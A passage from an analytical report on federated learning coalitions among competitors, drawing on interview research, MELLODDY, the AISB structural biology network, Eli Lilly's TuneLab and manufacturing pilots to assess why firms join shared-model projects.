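| General machine-learning research | 0 | 0 | 4 |

None of the interviewees worked for a manufacturer, and the listed applications don't include manufacturing, though some of the five people who worked across several fields may have had industrial customers. Eleven interviewees were working on systems in production and ten on proofs of concept. Only four worked for organisations that owned data, while ten worked for platforms, which have an interest in more coalitions forming. Kuo and colleagues looked for people with experience of federated learning, so the interviews are better evidence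 of how coalitions operate than of why other firms never start one.

### Contracts, coordinators and an inner circle

Every interviewee described a project that relied on an existing relationship and a legal contract. The contracts cover how training works, what data members must supply, who may use the model and what happens to a member that breaks the rules. They don't stop a member from sending false updates, but they give the others a way to retaliate. Some platforms relied on this instead of using differential privacy or similar techniques.

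Each project has a single trusted coordinator, so members can keep contact with one another to a minimum. An interviewee in finance said outside organisations wanted to talk only to the coordinator. In larger coalitions, a few experienced members form an "inner circle" that makes most decisions, while the rest are content to take part because they see the benefits.

Projects did best when a business needed the data urgently. One researcher in finance thought a project had failed because the researchers wanted the product more than the company did. The same researcher had to use industry-average fraud rates for a fraud-detection prototype because the company would not reveal its own. Another interviewee said many companies still keep their data in Excel sheets and so are not ready for any machine-learning project, let alone a joint one.

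These problems get little attention in the literature. Kuo and colleagues compared the interviews with the 200 most cited papers on federated learning between organisations. The papers concentrate on communication between computers and on differences in data, while the interviewees talked more about whether potential members had heard of the technique and what help they needed from a platform.

### MELLODDY, 2019 to 2022

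The best-documented coalitions of competitors are in the drug industry. Ten drug makers, including Amgen, AstraZeneca, Bayer and Novartis, began a three-year project called MELLODDY in 2019. Bio-IT World's *MELLODDY Using Federated Learning To Improve Drug Development* (2019) lists the other partners as a large AI company, four specialist organisations and two universities. Johnson & Johnson's Janssen led the drug makers, and the AI company Owkin coordinated the project.

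The companies wanted to predict how small molecules behave in biological tests, such as whether a molecule blocks a certain protein. According to Tech.eu's *EU-backed healthcare project rolls out platform for federated learning in drug discovery* (2022), they trained on results for more than 20 million molecules in over 40,000 tests. They shared the part of the network that learns to describe molecules. Because each company runs its own tests, it kept the final layers, which predict its test results, private. Each company also kept control of its data and could use any of the project's predictions.

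*MELLODDY* (Heyndrickx, Ceulemans and colleagues, 2023), which gives the final results, reports that all ten companies improved their own models. Depending on the company, the improvement was in models that sort molecules into classes, models that predict a quantity, or both. It was measured in aggregate over many tests, so some individual predictions may have got worse. The industry generally considered the gains modest, according to NetEase's *药企的私有数据，正在成为AI药物研发最强燃料* (2026), a Chinese article on drug makers' private data.

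Public grants covered about 45 per cent of the project's budget. World Pharma Today's *Major pharma companies including Novartis and Merck build federated learning platform* puts the total at €18.4 million, of which the drug makers contributed €10 million and the chipmaker NVIDIA €120,000, leaving about €8.3 million for the grants. The average drug maker therefore paid €1 million towards a three-year project that cost €1.84 million per company.

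Even with this support, MELLODDY was hard to start. *Paper comment* (2023), a blog post by a former student of project leader Hugo Ceulemans, describes the launch as painful and credits Ceulemans with a colossal effort. The author took part in the early discussions but is not a neutral source.

MELLODDY began and ended with ten drug makers, but it was a grant-funded project with a fixed term, so outsiders had little opportunity to join halfway and members had little reason to leave early. Its constant membership therefore doesn't show that good results fail to attract firms. After the first year, the partners had only begun to assess the business case and already planned to spend the next two years improving the model, according to VentureBeat's *Major pharma companies including Novartis and Merck build federated learning platform*.

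The members' subsequent decisions are more informative. At least three of the ten (Johnson & Johnson, AstraZeneca and Amgen) later joined other federated coalitions, which they probably would not have done if the first had been a waste of time.

### The AI Structural Biology network

Most modern drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body. A model that predicts the shape of a drug and a protein together can help chemists choose which molecules to make. Such models learn from structures that scientists have determined by experiment. The main public archive holds more than 240,000 structures, but Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* counts only about 10,600 that contain an approved or experimental drug. Drug makers have thousands more in their private files.

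The AISB network lets competing drug makers train models together on these private structures. Apheris, a Berlin company, supplies the software and coordinates the work. For the first project, members started with OpenFold3, an open-source model from Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University, and trained it further on their own structures.

| Date | Event | Companies named |
|---|---|---|
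| Early 2025 | Members of the network | AbbVie, Boehringer Ingelheim, Johnson & Johnson, Sanofi |
| March 2025 | First project starts | AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson |
| October 2025 | First project expands | Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda join the first two |
| September 2026 | First results published | The same five |
| September 2026 | Second project, AISB Bind, announced | AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson |

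Membership lists exaggerate how many firms contribute data. Two of the four companies on the early list, Boehringer Ingelheim and Sanofi, contributed to neither project. By autumn 2026 the network had nine members, but only six companies had signed up to train a model. The early list comes from Apheris' *Powering the AI Structural Biology Consortium to Help Accelerate Drug Discovery*, and the start date comes from Fierce Biotech's *BMS and Takeda dive into AI data pool*.

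Members choose which projects to join, and those that take part own the resulting model. There were no plans to offer the model outside the member companies, according to a March 2025 report in *Nature* quoted in Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold*.

### How much the drug makers gained

The five companies trained on 20,167 private structures and kept back another 1,056 for testing. Each company chose test structures from projects that were unlikely to appear in the others' training data. The two measures were how often the model got the fine structure right where the drug and protein meet, and how often it placed the drug molecule within two ångströms (0.2 millionths of a millimetre) of its true position.

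| Model | Contact area right | Drug molecule in the right place |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 before the project | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Boltz-2, the best public model tested | 40.9% | 36.5% |
| The five companies' shared model | 52.1% | 46.8% |

The gain came from the private structures. NetEase reports that the researchers also trained OpenFold3 using only public structures, up to November 2025, and the result was clearly worse than the shared model. The shared model also got better at predicting how proteins fit together, a task it had not been trained for. On 443 structures of several joined proteins, its success rate was 62.6 per cent, compared with about 40 per cent for public models.

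The improvement over OpenFold3 overstates what a company gains by joining, because the company could have used Boltz-2 without joining. Compared with Boltz-2, the gain is 10 or 11 percentage points. The company could also have trained a model on its own structures. Boltz's chief executive, Gabriele Corso, said his company had seen marked improvements when it did this with individual drug makers. Apheris reports that the shared model beat every model trained on one company's data, but its summary omits the margin, which determines V, the value of the better model.

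The results also allow a rough estimate of what a sixth company would add. The private structures nearly tripled the drug-related data, and the share of wrongly placed molecules fell by a quarter, from 71.1 to 53.2 per cent. Assuming enough data could eliminate every mistake, these figures fit the earlier learning curve with β at about 0.27. Another company with 4,000 structures would cut that share from 53.2 to about 51.5 per cent. The five members would gain less than two percentage points from admitting it, while the newcomer would gain about twelve over the best public model. As with the tenth machining firm, the outsider has much more reason to join than the members have to invite it.

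The tests used only the companies' private structures and did not include the usual public benchmarks or the newest rival models. Apheris, which published the figures, also sells the platform. Still, the test was hard and the gain was large, so these results are stronger than those from any of the factory experiments.

### What taking part required

According to Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*, each company in the first project had to approve and install the software, reserve computing power for the same month as the other four, and convert its structures to a common format. The companies also had to agree on which structures were good enough to include. NetEase says aligning the data was the hardest part of training, because file formats, names and notes differed so much between companies.

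Each company used 16 high-end graphics processors for almost a month, or about 11,500 processor-hours. At an assumed price of €5 per processor-hour, that would cost just under €60,000. Staff time, legal work and platform fees would add to that, but even a much larger bill would be small for a drug maker. When NVIDIA announced MELLODDY, it quoted Ceulemans as saying that a new drug takes an average of 13 years and close to $2 billion to bring to market. A machining firm that saves €45,000 a year by having fewer spindle failures has to weigh the cost of joining much more carefully.

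The companies trained in synchronized rounds, so no round could finish until the slowest company had. A delay of 24 seconds per round adds up to 40 minutes over a hundred rounds. To avoid longer delays, Apheris admitted companies to a training run only once their computers, software and security approvals were ready. The others waited for the next run.

The team also tried to extract the private structures from the finished model and found no usable leak. An attacker checking whether a molecule was in the training data would already need its full three-dimensional structure, so the attack would reveal little. This is reassuring for drug makers, but it is weaker evidence that factory data would be safe, because general patterns in that data can be sensitive too.

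### One company's models, shared in return for data

Eli Lilly chose a different arrangement for TuneLab, launched in September 2025. Lilly trained 18 models on private data that NetEase values at $1 billion, and offers them to small biotechnology companies. Companies that qualify pay nothing but must contribute data so that the models keep improving. Federated learning lets them contribute without giving Lilly the raw data.

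TuneLab avoids the start-up problem because the first small company to join gets useful models immediately, even if no other company joins. It also brings together firms of very different sizes, which coalitions with equal contributions rarely do. Lilly's own gain depends on how much the small companies' data improve the models, which neither the number of users nor the quality of the original models shows. Comparing the models before and after training on that data would be a better test.

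The small companies also depend on Lilly far more than AbbVie depends on Takeda. A lead firm that supplies most of the data can change the terms or close the programme, even if its partners have built their research around models they cannot replace. The companies in the AISB network own their model together, so no single company can change the terms or close the programme alone.

### Neutral coordinators

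Drug makers have also tried neutral coordinators. Apheris advertises that it has no drug programmes of its own and so does not compete with members. The FAITE coalition, which trains models to predict the properties of biological drugs such as antibodies, gave a similar role to the law firm Faegre Drinker. In November 2025, FAITE's members were AbbVie, Amgen, AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and the Belgian drug maker UCB. Faegre Drinker's *FAITE Assisted in Leveraging Federated Learning to Develop Predictive Models* (2026) describes the firm collecting information from the members and producing anonymised analyses that helped them design the work.

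Neutral coordinators still have interests of their own. Apheris runs five networks and benefits when they grow. Its new product, Foundry, packages capabilities that it first used in those networks. Apheris therefore has a reason to write standard contracts and reusable software, which make joining easier, but also to recruit members whose data would add little. A law firm paid for its time has less to gain from growth, but also less reason to build tools that later members could use.

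### Pilots and data exchange in industry

A running coalition of rivals would need separate firms, real production data, and members that choose to stay. The following manufacturing projects are easy to confuse, but each shows only some of these features. Siemens runs a federated system across two plants that both belong to one company. The EuProGigant project connected separate organisations in a pilot that used demonstration machines. Rachinger and colleagues measured a gain using data from several electronics manufacturers, but did not show that those manufacturers would keep training together.

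Catena-X, a data exchange for the car industry, lets car makers and suppliers share information, for instance to trace a faulty part or calculate a product's carbon footprint. A firm can take part without training any model, and it may join because an important customer expects it to. A growing number of suppliers would therefore not show that a shared model had attracted them. The same caution applies to national data-space projects and to Gaia-X, whose rules can support federated learning but also many other uses of data.

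In July 2025, Thor Wuest still described industry consortia for federated learning as a next step for American manufacturers. He argued in Smart Industry that talk of faster innovation is little help to a production manager who wants to know how sharing data will ease today's bottleneck. To supply the missing examples of failure, he suggested paying small manufacturers to make scrap parts on purpose when they have few orders. These firms would then earn income from idle machines and have valuable data to contribute.

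Researchers are also working on less demanding forms of cooperation. idw's *AI across borders* (2026) describes a method in which each organisation looks for causes and effects in its own data and sends a coordinator only a summary of the connections it finds. Two manufacturers with related production failures could use it to look for a common cause. Several of Kuo and colleagues' interviewees said from experience that joint statistics are easier to set up and evaluate than many rounds of model training. A machining coalition could begin by comparing failure rates for different bearings, as long as it protected each firm's figures.

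### Did better models attract members?

If a better model attracts members, firms should join after they see results. The AISB network's first project grew from two members to five before it had any results. The second project was announced after those results. Three of its four members were in the first project, and AstraZeneca is the only new one. Astex and Takeda, the other two members of the first project, have not joined the second.

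Much of the network's overall growth also came early. It had four named members at the start of 2025 and nine by autumn 2026, but NetEase was already reporting almost ten on 18 September, four days after *Nature* covered the results. Prospective members may have heard about progress privately, and a few months is a short time for a large company to negotiate a contract. But the public record does not yet show firms rushing to join a successful model.

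Three of the five companies agreed to a second project, which is a good sign because they know the shared model's value better than any outsider. Astex and Takeda did not continue, but that doesn't show that the results disappointed them. The second project predicts how strongly a molecule binds to a protein, while the first predicted only the shape they form together, and the two companies may have had other priorities. The three that continued had already installed and approved the software, so joining took less work the second time. Apheris expects later rounds to need less coordination for this reason. We therefore can't tell how much the three companies continued because the model was better and how much because joining was easier.

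The three companies that joined in October 2025 must have acted on expectations. Apheris' *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors* (2025) announced all three together, and Reuters' *Bristol Myers, Takeda to pool data for AI-based drug discovery* (2025) reported that the companies would contribute several thousand structures. Each newcomer could count on data from at least AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson, and perhaps from the other two newcomers. This is still a network effect, but it came from the promise of other firms' data and did not need a finished model.

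Companies may also want independence from a powerful supplier. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* argues that drug makers fund open-source models to avoid relying on Google, whose researchers developed AlphaFold, the best-known model for predicting protein shapes. In June 2026 the OpenFold Consortium, which develops the open models behind the AISB project, announced eleven new members, including the drug maker Daiichi Sankyo and several software companies. Anyone can use its models without joining, so members presumably join to influence what it builds or to make sure that it keeps going.

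Public grants explain much less about the AISB network than about MELLODDY, and no dominant customer is pressing these companies to join. It is harder to rule out the sales effort of the platform company, Apheris, which recruits members, organises their discussions and prepares their contracts. A successful result may bring in firms mainly by giving Apheris's sales staff a better argument. But Kuo and colleagues found that approaching organisations with no prior interest rarely works, which suggests that sales effort speeds up joining more than it creates demand.

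The clearest evidence would be a company that stayed out, saw the results, and then paid the full cost of joining. AstraZeneca comes closest, but it had already taken part in MELLODDY and FAITE and might have joined even without the new results.

### Which predictions the cases support

Tsoy and Konstantinov's model predicts that competitors will share when their data are of similar size, their products differ and the shared model lowers costs. The AISB network fits this well. The five companies contributed an average of about 4,000 structures each. They use the shared model in research, so patients and doctors never compare predictions, and medicines for different diseases do not compete. The interviews also support the prediction about similar data size, though members could insist on equal contributions because equality seems fair.

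The cases are also consistent with the theory that starting is the hardest part. MELLODDY had grants and a determined leader, TuneLab had a company willing to provide the first models, and the AISB network's first project began with two large firms. Some organisations that Kuo and colleagues interviewed joined because a research programme paid them. This doesn't prove there was a tipping point, since a coalition could need help at the start and still grow slowly afterwards. After a true tipping point, a coalition should grow rapidly without help, and the AISB network has not yet shown such growth.

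Joining does seem to take less work for later members. One platform interviewee hoped that newcomers would not have to repeat the work of setting standards. In the AISB project, a solution to one company's formatting problem could help the others too. Such reusable work may matter as much to a coalition's growth as a more accurate model.

In the models with open entry, small firms always want to join, but real coalitions consist mostly of large companies. One interviewee expected the first major federated project in finance to come from two big banks, because a small firm has too little data and influence to persuade the others. This fits the models in which members must invite new firms. Small companies get in when a larger one wants their data, as with TuneLab, and they provide that data in exchange for access.

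The elaborate theory of rewards has the least support. Companies prefer equal contributions, a contract and a coordinator they trust, and they negotiate special concerns case by case. This may work because most coalitions are still small and their members similar. The arrangement would suit ten machining firms with about four failures each, but it would exclude a workshop with only one failure to contribute, even a very unusual one.

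Outside alternatives could also limit growth. OpenBind, a British-led project that began in June 2025, aims to publish more than 500,000 structures of proteins with small molecules within five years, about 25 times the number of private structures in the AISB project. If it succeeds, public models may catch up, and members will have less reason to pay for a shared one. Manufacturers are less exposed to this risk, because public laboratories are unlikely to run thousands of milling spindles to failure and publish the readings.
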